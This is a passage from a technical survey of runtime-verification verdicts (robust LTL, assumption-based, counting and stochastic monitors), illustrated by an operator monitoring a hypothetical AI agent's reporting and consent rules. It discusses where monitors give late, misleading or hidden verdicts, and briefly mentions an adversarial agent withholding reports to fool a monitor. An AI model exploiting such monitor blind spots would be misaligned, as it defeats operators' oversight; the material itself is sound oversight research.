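In general, Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that k + 1 opinions suffice for any rule with alternation number k. They also prove that for every k below n, some rule with alternation number k needs at least k opinions, and that for k = n some rule needs n + 1. The lower bound extends the chain argument above. With three monitors, the chain becomes a surface of triangles, where each corner is one monitor's final view and each triangle is a set of views that can occur together. With more monitors, the triangles become higher-dimensional cells. They build a rule for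 which smaller groups of monitors already need several opinions, and colour each corner by the opinion returned there. Sperner's lemma, a theorem about colourings of subdivided triangles and their higher-dimensional versions, then guarantees that some cell has a different colour at every corner. The full group therefore needs one more opinion than the smaller groups.

The definition of the alternation number changed twice as the work moved to temporal logic. The journal version by Bonakdarpour and colleagues gives the response rule a very different alternation number than the conference paper does.

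| Version | What grows | Alternation number of the response rule | Number of values that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraigniaud and colleagues, 2014 | the set of monitors whose records count | at most n | alternation number + 1 |
| Conference paper, 2016 | the trace | infinite | 2k + 4, where k = ⌈(min(alternation number, n) − 1)/2⌉ |
| Journal version | knowledge of the latest state | 2 | 2⌈alternation number/2⌉ + 4 |

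The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For ten monitors and the response rule, the conference formula gives 14 values and the journal formula gives 6. The journal's definition fits the problem better because the monitors have already shared their records of earlier steps. They can disagree only about the latest step, so a long history of tasks and reports adds no further disagreement. The journal version also proves that for every alternation number k, some rule needs at least k + 1 values, which is close to the number that suffices.

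These results assume that all the monitors can sample, communicate and return a verdict before the system takes its next step, which may not be possible if the system is fast. They also assume that monitors may crash but never return false information. Castañeda and Rodríguez drop the timing assumption and study full asynchrony, where monitors cannot in general detect the real-time order of events.

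### Rules about a share of many objects

Medhat and colleagues needed more verdicts for a different reason. Their logic, LTL4-C, expresses rules about how many objects satisfy a condition, such as "at least half of the files that appear in the trace are closed after opening":

A≥50% f : intrace(f) ⇒ (opened(f) U close(f))

The monitor sorts the trace by file and creates a separate RV-LTL monitor for each file when that file first appears. It then counts how many files have each verdict and compares the counts with the threshold. The verdict is conclusively true for a closed file, presumably false for an open one, and conclusively false for one that failed to open.

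The rule as a whole can have six verdicts, because LTL4-C adds "currently true" and "currently false" to RV-LTL's four. Falcone and colleagues used the same two names for their middle verdicts, but here they mean that enough individual files have conclusive verdicts to decide the comparison for now. New files could still change the percentage. With ten files, the verdict arises as follows:

| Closed | Still open | Failed to open | Verdict | Reason |
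|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | currently true | half are conclusively true |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | presumably false | too few are closed, but closing one more would be enough |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | currently false | closing every open file would not be enough |

If files can be reopened, the inner rule becomes G(opened(f) U close(f)). This rule is then only presumably true for a closed file, so the whole rule can be "presumably true" but never "currently true". A threshold of 50% never gives a final verdict, because more files can always appear, but a threshold of 100% can, because one conclusive violation makes the whole rule false.

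Counting can also separate the late run from the regular run if each task has its own number. For example, a rule could require that at least 60% of tasks get a report. After step 7, the late run has one report for two tasks (50%) and gets "presumably false", while the regular run has two for three (67%) and gets "currently true". Alice would agree with both verdicts, but the threshold was chosen to produce them. At 70%, both runs would get "presumably false". A percentage also doesn't show how long a task has been waiting.

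Medhat and colleagues tested how fast they could monitor such rules on a computer with an Intel Xeon E5-1650 processor (which they list as having 12 cores), an Nvidia Tesla K20c graphics processor (GPU) and 32 GB of memory. The traces ranged from 16,384 to 8,388,608 events, and they ran each experiment 20 times. A speed-up below 1 in the table means the GPU version was slower.

| Case | GPU speed-up over one core | GPU speed-up over all cores | CPU use: GPU version, one core, all cores |
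|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server: at least 95% of requests get a response | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.78 to 1.59 | 78%, 86%, 1.15% (probably a misprint for 115%) |
| Dropbox: each user's average upload size falls below a limit | 1.8 to 3.6 | 0.83 to 1.18 | 64%, 82%, 598% |
| YouTube cache: no request goes outside for a stored video | 6.3 on average | 1.75 on average | 73%, 95%, 680% |

The GPU helped most where the trace contained many separate objects. On the web server, which had few, the version that used all the processor's cores was faster on small traces. The introduction gives an average sevenfold speed-up over a single core, more than the results section supports. The GPU version's main advantage over the multi-core version is that it leaves most of the processor free for the monitored program. The experiments did not test whether six verdicts help an engineer more than four.

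### Final on one device, final everywhere

*Predictive Semantics for Past-CTL Runtime Monitors* (Audrito, Stolz and Torta, 2022) also uses six verdicts, for swarms of devices such as drones that exchange messages. Its rules concern only the past, along the paths that messages have taken, so each rule is either true or false at every event. The extra verdicts record how long that answer will last. It may hold only for now, for all later events on the same device, or for every later event on any device that messages from the current event can reach.

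Once a device learns of a backup, "a backup has been made" is true for every event its messages reach. A verdict can also be final on one device only. One of the paper's rules requires a device to have been aware of a backup ever since it last had reason to believe that the system had always worked. This rule is false forever on a device that hears of a failure first, but true forever on one that hears of the backup first. A single "final" verdict would hide this difference. The authors illustrate the logic with small examples and leave tests on a realistic swarm to later work.

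### One run, one monitor

With a single device, every later event happens on that device, so the two kinds of final verdict coincide and the six values of Audrito and colleagues reduce to four. Similarly, the formula in the conference paper by Bonakdarpour and colleagues gives k = 0 for n = 1, and the case k = 0 is RV-LTL.

An operator could still give a single monitor the larger set of values. With k = 2, the late run would end on ⊥1 for the response rule and the regular run on ⊥2, because the FLTL verdict changes from true to false once in the late run and twice in the regular one. The final verdicts would then differ, but in the wrong direction if the index is read as a degree of certainty. A violation would be more certain in the regular run, where the agent keeps finishing its tasks and receiving new ones, than in the late run, where the agent has stopped reporting.

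## 2018 to 2022: verdicts that grade a violation or state an assumption

Presumptive verdicts leave two limits of LTL3 in place. First, once the agent has deleted something without consent, the verdict on the consent rule is permanently "false", whether the agent breaks the rule only once or at every later step. Robust LTL addresses this by grading violations. Second, while a rule is open, the monitor uses only the trace, even if the operator knows a good deal about how the agent works. Assumption-based runtime verification addresses this by giving the monitor a model of the system.

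### Degrees of "always"

Suppose the operator wants a report at every step, written G a. In LTL, a run with one missing report violates this rule just as a run with no reports does. Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider designed robust LTL (rLTL) to tell such runs apart. It evaluates four rules, each weaker than the one before, and writes 1 for satisfied and 0 for violated:

| Reports come | G a | FG a | GF a | F a | Value |
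|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at every step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1111 |
| at every step from some point on, but not before | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0111 |
| infinitely often, with infinitely many gaps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| at least once, but only finitely often | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0000 |

These values describe infinite runs. Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018), in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, extended them to prefixes by applying the LTL3 test to each bit. A bit is 1 if every infinite continuation makes it 1, 0 if every continuation makes it 0, and "?" otherwise. Before the first state, the verdict on G a is ????. It then develops like this:

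| Prefix | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a | ???1 | ???1 | ???1 |
| no a, no a, a | 0??? | 0??? | 0??1 |

The first report satisfies F a, and the first missing report violates G a. In the paper's example, a drone should fly stably throughout its mission but takes off in bad weather. An LTL3 monitor returns "false" at once and never changes it. The robust monitor returns 0??? and moves to 0??1 when the drone stabilises.

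The verdict cannot change again after that. The two middle bits depend on what happens in the long run, so no prefix can determine them for G a. If the drone becomes unstable again and stays that way for an hour, the verdict is still 0??1. Likewise, the verdict for the consent rule is 0??1 after one clean step and one breach, and it stays there whether the agent never repeats the breach or repeats it a thousand times. Mascle and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the middle bits and leave it to later work.

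A verdict consists of zeros, then question marks, then ones, with any of the three possibly missing. Fifteen strings have this form, and all but 0011 and 0001 can occur: 0000, 000?, 00??, 00?1, 0???, 0??1, 0?11, 0111, ????, ???1, ??11, ?111 and 1111. If an empty state follows a prefix forever, whatever holds infinitely often also holds from some point on, so the second and third bits agree. No prefix can therefore fix them at 0 and 1, which rules out 0011. Likewise, repeating the whole prefix forever makes the third and fourth bits agree, which rules out 0001.

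Each bit satisfies impartiality and anticipation, because a 0 or 1 is final and comes as early as possible. Negation turns 1111 into 0000 and every other value into 1111, so negating 0111 twice gives 0000 rather than 0111. The values therefore do not form a verdict domain in the sense of Bauer and colleagues.

### When an assumption fails once

Grading is more useful for rules that depend on an assumption. Let o mean that a tool server is online and l that the agent writes a log entry. The rule G o → G l requires the agent to write a log entry at every step if the server is always online. In LTL, a single outage satisfies the rule, even if the agent never writes a log entry.

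Robust implication has the value 1111 if the guarantee's value is at least as high as the assumption's, and otherwise has the guarantee's value.

| Server online | Agent logs | G o | G l | Rule in LTL | Rule in robust LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | all steps but one | 1111 | 0111 | false | 0111 |
| all steps but one | all steps but one | 0111 | 0111 | true | 1111 |
| all steps but one | first step only | 0111 | 0001 | true | 0001 |
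| all steps but one | never | 0111 | 0000 | true | 0000 |

A brief outage thus excuses a brief lapse in logging but not a permanent one. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes this as keeping the violation of the guarantee proportional to the violation of the assumption. The operator has to keep the implication arrow in the formula, though, because the usual rewriting, ¬G o ∨ G l, brings back the loophole. In this logic, the negation of any value below 1111 is 1111.

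This helps a monitor less than the table suggests. If the server is offline at step 1 and the agent logs that step, LTL3 returns a final "true", which is misleading. The robust monitor avoids this, but its verdict of ???1 gives little information. No prefix settles the first three bits, because the rest of the run can always make the agent's lapses worse than the server's, or the reverse.

### What the benchmark results measure

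The monitor is built as for LTL3, but with five automata, one for each truth value. It runs all five in parallel and compares the values that remain possible. After "no a, then a", the possible values are 0111, 0011 and 0001. They agree only on the first and last bits, so the output is 0??1. The monitor's worst-case size grows at the same doubly exponential rate as for LTL3.

Mascle and colleagues tested their tool on the 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues had used:

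| | LTL3 | Robust LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorable formulas | 54 | 97 |
| Largest monitor | 6 states | 8 states |
| Usual construction time for the 54 formulas monitorable in both | about 0.1 s | about 2.6 s |

The robust monitor had more distinct outputs for 76 of the 97 formulas. Robust monitors were about 1.5 times as large on average for the 54 formulas monitorable in both logics. Starting Java for each formula accounts for part of the extra construction time, according to the paper.

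The jump from 54 to 97 is less impressive than it looks, because a formula counts as monitorable in robust LTL unless some prefix leaves all four bits open forever. For the response rule, only the last bit, which stands for F(r → F a), ever settles. It requires just one step at which no task arrives or a report comes then or later, so an idle step is enough. Step 2 is empty in both the late run and the regular run, so the verdict is ???? at step 1 and ???1 from step 2 onwards. The operator could switch the monitor off then, before the agent has reported on anything. Many of the response formulas in the detailed results have a monitor like this, with two states and two outputs.

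The authors also suggest refining the open bits by asking what would happen if the end of the trace repeated forever. This would bring a kind of presumptive verdict into robust LTL. On the two runs, the result depends on how much of the trace repeats:

| What repeats forever after step 7 | Late run | Regular run |
|---|---|---|
| the last state | 0111 | 0001 |
| the last two states | 0111 | 1111 |

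If only the last state repeats, as presumed in RV-LTL, the late run counts as a mild violation and the regular run as a severe one, the opposite of Alice's ranking. If the last two states repeat, the regular run alternates between reports and tasks, so every task gets its report and the ranking agrees with hers. Robust LTL does not determine which of these futures to presume.

### True or false under a model

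An operator usually knows something about the agent before it starts. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, let the monitor use such knowledge in the form of a model, which describes the infinite runs that the system should be able to produce. The model can be a detailed design or a single constraint. The monitor considers only the runs of the model that fit what it has observed so far, and returns

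- true under the assumption, if there are such runs and all of them satisfy the rule;
- false under the assumption, if there are such runs and all of them violate the rule;
- unknown, if some satisfy it and others violate it;
- out of model, if there are no such runs.

If the model allows every run and the monitor can observe every proposition, the fourth verdict never occurs and the other three are the verdicts of LTL3.

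In their tests, Cimatti and colleagues assumed that a proposition s starts to hold at most twice. Under this assumption, G(p → F s) becomes false as soon as p occurs after the second stretch of s has ended. The equivalent for the agent is a model in which it can send at most two reports per session. The table applies the definition to the response rule with this model and two others.

| Model of the agent | Late run, after step 7 | Regular run, after step 7 |
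|---|---|---|
| No restriction | unknown | unknown |
| It sends at most two reports | unknown | false, since step 7 |
| If no report comes within two steps of a task, none ever comes | false, since step 6 | unknown |
| Every task gets a report within two steps | out of model, since step 6 | true, since the start |

Under a limit of two reports, the regular run has used both by step 6, so the task at step 7 can never get one, while the late run still has one left. The two models with a two-step limit separate the runs as Alice would, because they include the pattern she inferred from the finished tasks. The operator has to choose a limit in advance, and a poor choice, such as the quota of two reports, rejects the wrong run.

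To compute the verdict, the monitor keeps two sets of states. The first contains the states the model could be in now if the run will satisfy the rule, and the second contains those it could be in now if the run will violate it. Each observation updates both sets. If only the first is empty, the verdict is "false". If only the second is empty, the verdict is "true". If both are empty, the run is out of model. The same method works when the monitor can observe only some of the propositions, because the sets then contain more states.

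### What "out of model" means

Suppose the operator has assumed at most two reports and the regular run continues as Alice expects, with a report at step 9. The verdict then changes from "false" to "out of model". The agent did answer its task, and the earlier "false" was wrong because the model was wrong. "True" and "false" are therefore final only while the run stays within the model. Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, calls the models assumptions because a real system may behave differently from its model. Tian adds that other verdict sets could also include "out of model" once their monitors rely on assumptions.

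An LTL3 monitor given the formula "if the model holds, then the rule holds" would return "true" as soon as the run left the model, so it would not have the same effect. This is the same loophole as with the tool server. An earlier proposal by Leucker used a model to predict verdicts but left the verdict undefined when the run left the model.

The fourth verdict can also hide a real violation. Suppose the operator assumes that the agent deletes without consent at most once. The first such deletion makes the consent rule false, whether or not the monitor uses the model. A second deletion changes the verdict to "out of model", although the agent has now broken the rule twice. The operator can keep a lasting record of violations by logging the earlier verdict or running a plain LTL3 monitor alongside.

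Cimatti and colleagues let the operator reset a monitor that would otherwise have nothing more to report after a violation. The monitor then applies the rule from the current step onwards but keeps the information it has gathered about the run. If the operator resets it after the first unauthorised deletion, the verdict becomes "true", because the model allows no second one. Restarting the monitor from scratch would erase its record of the first deletion, and the verdict would be "unknown".

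### Tests and cost

Cimatti and colleagues generated monitors for 55 standard LTL patterns, with and without the assumption that s starts to hold at most twice. The assumption made eight more patterns monitorable. They then ran the monitors on 500 random traces of 50 states, all consistent with the assumption. For 15 patterns, the assumption led to an earlier conclusive verdict on some traces, and for five of these it did so on more than 50 traces. In the two patterns they plot, both about responses within a limited period, the assumption made a difference on 372 and 288 traces.

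The paper concedes that this assumption may look artificial, and adds a simplified factory line. Bottles move along a belt, receive a red ingredient at position 0 and a green one at position 1, and must contain both at position 2. A fault that the monitor cannot observe directly may prevent filling. In one trace, a fault occurs at state 4. The monitor with the factory model returns "false" at state 6, while the bottle is still at position 0, and the monitor without the model returns it only at state 10. In a real factory, the earlier warning would leave time to remove the bottle. But this trace came from asking a model checker for a case where the monitors differ, so it shows that early warnings are possible, not how often they occur.

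According to Tian, monitoring under assumptions is in general as complex as model checking, so it may no longer be lightweight. One group of outside users had this problem with NuRV, the tool that implements the method, and did not use it in the end. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) reports that even with simplified models, the smallest file NuRV generated was 26.04 MB, while the largest from the group's own tool was 582 KB.

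*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) extended assumption-based monitoring to systems with infinitely many states. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) used assumptions to get more precise verdicts when some inputs are missing or inexact.

### Stopping the agent at step 7

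Tian objects to splitting "?" into two presumptive verdicts, arguing in the thesis that without extra information it is not meaningful to call one outcome more probable than the other. This is a fair objection to presumptive verdicts as forecasts, but it does not affect Leucker's reading, in which they give the verdict that would apply if the trace ended now.

After step 7, the robust LTL verdict on the consent rule is ???1 in both runs. The assumption-based verdict, which relies on a model of the agent's normal behaviour, is "unknown" unless the model restricts deletions. An operator who has just killed the agent needs more than either verdict provides. Both runs are over and contain no breach, so RV-LTL's "presumably true" is more helpful.

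A model can close this gap if the log records the end of the run and the model includes an "end" event after which every state is empty, much like the padding that Artale and colleagues describe. If the operator kills the agent after step 7 and the log records the end at step 8, only empty states can follow. The monitor then returns "true" on the consent rule and "false" on the response rule for both runs, even though the last task of the regular run arrived only one step before the end.

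## 2018 to 2025: predicting the outcome from the run so far

A two-step limit separates the late run from the regular run, but in assumption-based monitoring the operator has to choose that limit and write it into a model. Bartocci and colleagues let the monitor derive it from the trace. They object that earlier semantics, including RV-LTL and the breakpoint method of Morgenstern and colleagues, judge a prefix by the rule and the obligations still open when the trace stops. At step 7 the agent still has one report to deliver in each run, so the verdicts match. The breakpoint method keeps a little information about the past, but it doesn't record how long any task waited, which is the basis of Alice's judgement.

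### Two step counts for every formula

For each formula and each step, the monitor computes a pair (s, f), where s is the fewest further steps that could show the formula to be true and f is the fewest that could show it to be false. Either value can instead be ∞, which means that only an infinite continuation could give that result, or "−", which means that no continuation could. Every number is smaller than ∞, and ∞ is smaller than "−". Adding 1 to either symbol leaves it unchanged.

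| Formula at step i | Pair |
|---|---|
| p, at a recorded step | (0, −) if p holds there, (−, 0) if it does not |
| p, after the end of the trace | (0, 0) |
| ¬φ | the pair for φ, swapped |
| φ ∨ ψ | the smaller s and the larger f |
| X φ | the pair for φ at step i + 1, with 1 added to both entries |
| F φ, at a recorded step | the pair for φ ∨ X F φ |
| F φ, after the end of the trace | the pair for φ, joined with (−, ∞) by the rule for "or" |

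A proposition gets (0, 0) after the end of the run because the next state could contain it or lack it. A disjunction takes the smaller s of its two parts because only one has to hold, and the larger f because both have to fail. G φ is defined as ¬F ¬φ, as usual, and "until" unfolds step by step in the same way as F.

Bartocci and colleagues call this a counting semantics. It counts steps, whereas the counting semantics of Medhat and colleagues counts objects.

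The response rule contains the formula r → F a, which is ¬r ∨ F a. Its pairs on the two seven-step runs are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late run, F a | (2, −) | (1, −) | (0, −) | (4, ∞) | (3, ∞) | (2, ∞) | (1, ∞) | (0, ∞) |
| Late run, r → F a | (2, −) | (0, −) | (0, −) | (4, ∞) | (0, −) | (0, −) | (0, −) | (0, ∞) |
| Regular run, F a | (2, −) | (1, −) | (0, −) | (2, −) | (1, −) | (0, −) | (1, ∞) | (0, ∞) |
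| Regular run, r → F a | (2, −) | (0, −) | (0, −) | (2, −) | (0, −) | (0, −) | (1, ∞) | (0, ∞) |

The report for the task at step 1 comes two steps later, which gives (2, −). The late run's second task has no report in the trace. Its report could come at step 8 at the earliest, four steps after the task, and the formula would be violated only if the report never came, which gives (4, ∞). At steps without a new task, r → F a is true immediately.

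No finite continuation can confirm or refute the response rule, so its pair is (∞, ∞) at every step, and only the pairs for its parts give useful information.

### From pairs to five verdicts

The five verdicts are ordered false < presumably false < inconclusive < presumably true < true. The monitor chooses one by the form of the pair, where b and c stand for finite numbers that reach beyond the end of the trace:

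- If no continuation can make the formula false, the verdict is "true". If none can make it true, the verdict is "false".
- For (b, ∞), the monitor looks up how long the same formula took to come true at earlier steps. If at least one of those waits was b steps or longer, the verdict is "presumably true". If all were shorter, it is "presumably false". If there were none, the monitor works the verdict out from the formula's parts.
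- For (∞, b), the monitor does the same with the negated formula and reverses the verdict.
- For (b, c), it makes both comparisons and follows the one that gives the stronger prediction. A tie sends it to the parts.
- For (∞, ∞), it goes straight to the parts.

For the response rule, "going to the parts" means taking the lowest verdict on r → F a over all recorded steps and the position just after the end. In the late run, the longest completed wait before step 4 is two steps, and the open one will last at least four. Step 4 is therefore presumably false, and so is the whole rule. In the regular run, the task at step 7 could get its report after one step, which is within the two steps that earlier tasks took. Nothing else in the trace is worse than presumably true, so the rule is presumably true. Alice finally gets the verdicts she expects. (One sentence in the paper's related-work section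 lists the two verdicts in the reverse order, but the introduction and the worked tables have them right.)

Applying the definitions to each shorter prefix shows when the runs separate:

| Verdict after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late run | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false |
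| Regular run | presumably false | presumably false | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true | presumably true |

The late run turns negative at step 6 because a report at step 7 would already be one step later than the earlier report. The regular run turns negative at step 9 if it continues and no report comes at that step.

The first two verdicts are less impressive because no task has received a report by that point. The monitor falls back on the proposition a, which has been false at every step so far, and predicts that it will stay false. So unless an agent reports on its first task in the same step, the monitor presumes failure until the report arrives. Bartocci and colleagues suggest extending the method to a database of traces, which would help here because the operator could supply waits from earlier sessions.

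The comparison has to use r → F a, not just F a. In another of their examples, tasks arrive at steps 2 and 5, the only report comes at step 3, and the trace stops at step 6. Counted from the start of the trace, the report took two steps, so a two-step wait for the next one looks normal. But no task was waiting during the first of those steps, so the first task waited only one step. The monitor compares the second task's wait with that one-step wait and returns "presumably false".

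On the consent rule, the verdicts are the same as in RV-LTL. The monitor gives the fifth verdict, "inconclusive", when the steps so far support both outcomes equally. For example, X X X a requires a report at the fourth step, and the verdict is inconclusive after one step with a report and one without.

In RV-LTL, "presumably" marks the verdict that would apply if the run ended at that point, but here it marks a forecast about a run that continues. If the agent exits by itself after step 7 of the regular run, "presumably true" is wrong, because the last task will never get its report. If the operator kills the agent at that point, the verdict is still useful, because it suggests that the agent was on schedule when it was stopped.

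### Ten worked cases

Bartocci and colleagues tested the idea on nine formulas and eight short traces, which they combined into ten cases and worked out by hand. LTL3 returns "?" in all ten. Several of the cases repeat complaints that Morgenstern and colleagues had made about FLTL:

| Rule | Trace | RV-LTL | Counting semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| G X a | a report at every step | presumably false | presumably true |
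| Two response rules joined by "and" | every task answered after one step, one always open | presumably false | presumably true |
| FG p ∨ FG ¬p | p changes every two steps and has just changed again | presumably true | presumably false |
| FG p ∨ FG ¬p | the same at first, then no change for the last five steps | presumably true | presumably true |

The breakpoint method corrects such verdicts only in the long run, while the counting semantics gives a sensible answer at the step where the trace stops, though that answer depends on which step it is. The traces in the last two rows are 13 steps long. If they had stopped at step 5 or step 9, the verdict on both would be presumably false, because the long stable stretch would not have happened yet.

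These examples were picked to illustrate strengths and weaknesses. The paper claims that the verdicts closely follow human intuition, but it doesn't test this with engineers or count how often the predictions come true on recorded runs.

The paper openly acknowledges weaknesses, including that its method can give equivalent formulas different verdicts. Suppose the agent must keep producing either reports (a) or log entries (l) forever. It reports at steps 1 to 4, logs at steps 1, 3 and 5, and does neither at step 6. The operator can write the rule as G(F a ∨ F l), GF(a ∨ l) or GF a ∨ GF l, which are equivalent in LTL. The first two versions are presumably false, because one signal or the other came at every step before step 6, so the one-step wait is the longest so far. The third is presumably true, because log entries alone have skipped a step before. By contrast, RV-LTL returns the same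 verdict for all three, since none contains a next operator.

A monitor can warn too late or too early when a system has a fast and a slow mode, even under a single, well-written rule. The monitor compares an open task with the longest wait so far, so after one task takes fifty steps in slow mode, it allows every later task fifty steps. If the agent then hangs in fast mode, where it normally answers in two steps, the warning comes far too late. The warning can also come too early. In one example, the agent signals a report at each of the first six steps, including those where tasks arrive, but not at step 7, when the third task arrives. The verdict is "presumably false", although this agent has been more prompt than the one in the regular run.

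In the last of the paper's problem cases, p holds at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with each gap twice as long as the one before. GF p is true, yet the monitor returns "presumably false" about half the time, whenever the current gap has grown longer than the previous one. The recurrence criterion of Morgenstern and colleagues allows this, since positive verdicts also keep coming. The counting semantics meets that criterion for the response rule too, because the verdict is positive whenever no task is open, and a task that waits forever eventually waits longer than any earlier task did, which makes the verdict negative.

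The monitor can evaluate a trace in polynomial time, whereas finding the LTL3 verdict for a given formula and prefix is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The monitor needs less computation because it works only with the parts of a formula, so it does not detect what follows from logic alone. For example, p ∨ ¬p is "inconclusive" before the first state, and X a ∨ X ¬a is only "presumably true" after one state. A "true" or "false" from this monitor always agrees with LTL3, so the semantics is impartial, but like FLTL4 it does not anticipate.

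### Looking ahead in the program

Bartocci and colleagues contrast their monitor, which only observes the run, with a predictive semantics from 2012 that needs access to the program. Under that semantics, static analysis of the code determines the next stretch of the trace in advance, and the monitor takes that stretch into account in its verdict.

Leucker's *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* gives a more general definition, based on a simplified version of the program that allows every run of the real program and possibly more. As in assumption-based monitoring, the monitor considers only the continuations that this version allows. If the simplified version allows all traces, the result is LTL3. If it is the program itself, the verdict before the first step is already the model-checking result, and computing it takes as much work as model checking. The operator can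 choose any level of simplification in between. In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the formula and singly exponential in the simplified program.

Suppose the code shows that the agent can never report again after a fatal error. A predictive monitor would then return "false" on the response rule as soon as a fatal error occurs with a task open, whereas the counting semantics would need to wait for a delay longer than any before it. The predictive verdict follows from the code, unlike the operator's guess of a two-step limit, so it is as reliable as the code analysis. Leucker later added a fourth verdict, equivalent to "out of model", which should occur only if the analysis is wrong.

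*Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a model from the design phase to monitor a rover that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. If the rover measures high radiation, it must return to the entrance and abort the mission. "Every high reading leads to an abort" is a response rule, so an LTL3 monitor could never return "true" for it. The predictive monitor returns "true" right after the high reading, before the abort, because every continuation in the model contains an abort. At the same moment, it returns "false" for "the mission will be completed". If the rover departs from the model, the monitor reports this with a separate verdict and stops predicting.

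Ferrando and colleagues also deal with runs that end. Their model adds an endless series of "skip" steps after every finished mission, so the monitor includes the ending among the possible continuations. They describe their three verdicts as a collapsed version of a richer set, with "possibly true" and "possibly false" merged into one inconclusive verdict. This is reasonable for a rover with a detailed and trusted model, but an operator without such a model would lose the only verdicts that give any information about an open task.

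### A prediction with a confidence score

A verdict of "presumably true" doesn't show how much evidence supports it. The regular run has completed two tasks, and the verdict would be the same after two thousand. In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, Javier Esparza and Vincent Fischer describe a monitor that returns a prediction, true or false, and a confidence score that it updates at every step.

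This requires assuming that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states. A Markov chain moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and never change. The monitor needs no description of the chain or its size, but it must be able to identify the state at every step. It also needs a number p_min that is no greater than the probability of any possible transition.

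The monitor first translates the rule into a deterministic automaton and tracks the automaton's state along with the system's. A prediction then takes three steps:

1. Draw a graph of the states and transitions observed so far.
2. Find the part of the graph that the run could no longer leave if no other transitions existed. There is exactly one such part, because the trace is a single path, and it contains the current state.
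3. Assume that the run will visit every state in that part again and again. Return "true" if such a run satisfies the rule and "false" if it violates it.

If the automaton shows that the rule is permanently true or false, the monitor returns that verdict, as in LTL3. If the current state is new, the monitor returns "?" because there is no evidence yet of what follows.

The justification is a maximum-likelihood argument. The chain most likely to produce the trace has exactly the observed transitions, with probabilities equal to their observed frequencies. Any extra transition would take probability away from the observed ones and make the trace less likely. In the most likely chain, the run stays in the final part of the graph and, with probability 1, visits all of it infinitely often. The probability that the run satisfies the rule is therefore 0 or 1, so the monitor never has to round a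 value like 0.6 to a verdict.

The prediction can be wrong only if the real chain has an exit from that part which the run has not taken yet. Let m be the number of times the run has left the least-visited state there. If the exit is at that state, the run has passed it by m times, and each time the chance of doing so was at most 1 − p_min. The confidence score is therefore

(1 / (1 − p_min))^m.

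The score is a likelihood ratio. A score of 10 means that the trace is at least ten times as likely under the best chain as under any chain in which the prediction might fail. It isn't the probability that the prediction is right. Esparza and Fischer avoid that probability because it would require treating the system as a random draw from a known collection, whereas people design systems. The bound p_min is essential because without it, a chain with a very unlikely exit could make the trace almost as likely as a chain with no exit, and the score could never rise above 1.

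With probability 1, a run of a finite chain eventually enters a part that it cannot leave and visits every state in it infinitely often. Once the run has visited all of those states, the prediction is correct and stays correct, and m grows without limit, so the confidence does too. This is a stronger guarantee than the one Morgenstern and colleagues give for recurrence rules, where negative verdicts may continue forever on a run that satisfies the rule. The stronger guarantee depends on the assumption about the system, which excludes an adversarial agent that withholds each report until the monitor issues a negative verdict.

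The paper's experiment uses an artificial family of chains with two final parts, one where runs satisfy the rule and one where they violate it. The task is to estimate the probability that a run satisfies the rule, which is about 0.58, from 100 sampled runs and a fixed total number of steps. One method divides the steps equally among the runs. The other follows each run until its confidence reaches 100, then starts the next, and stops when the steps run out. When the satisfying part is small, the second method gets close to the correct value much sooner. When that part is large, the second method becomes less efficient because it takes many steps to visit every state often enough. Esparza and Fischer call the experiment illustrative, and it gives little evidence of how the monitor would perform on real software.

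### An agent that changes during the run

Suppose the monitor can identify only three states: a task arrives, the agent reports, or neither happens. On the response rule, the monitor returns "?" for the first three steps of either run, because each state is new, and "true" from step 4 on. At step 7 the late run has m = 1, because the agent has reported once, and the regular run has m = 2. With p_min = 0.1, the scores are about 1.11 and 1.23. Both are close to the minimum of 1, which is reasonable after seven steps. A score of 100 would need m = 44.

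The monitor returns "true" for the late run, the opposite of Alice's verdict. A Markov chain doesn't record how long it has been in a state, so three empty steps with a task open count no more against the agent than one. The agent reported from the "neither" state once, at step 3, and under the assumption it will do so again with probability 1. If the agent has crashed and every later state is empty, the monitor keeps returning "true" forever. The operator's only warning is that the monitor's score never rises above 1.11.

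The theorem still holds in that case, but the agent doesn't meet its assumption, because a crashed agent and a waiting one are in different states that this monitor cannot distinguish. If the log marked a crash, say from step 5 of the late run, the monitor would return "?" at step 5 and "false" from step 6, with rising confidence. So a chain can change its behaviour during a run as long as the change is visible in the state. Esparza and Fischer name partial information about the state as a subject for later work.

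An agent that only slows down is less of a problem here than in the counting semantics. The prediction depends on which transitions have occurred, not how often, so it doesn't change if the agent starts taking fifty steps to answer instead of two.

Recording more about the agent solves only part of the problem. If the agent's next action depends on everything it has read in the session, the full state has to include the whole session, so no state ever repeats and the monitor returns "?" at every step. The operator would have to choose a small set of states that still captures what matters, and can't tell from the score whether that choice was good. Changing the agent's instructions or its underlying model partway through also breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities, unless the log marks the change.

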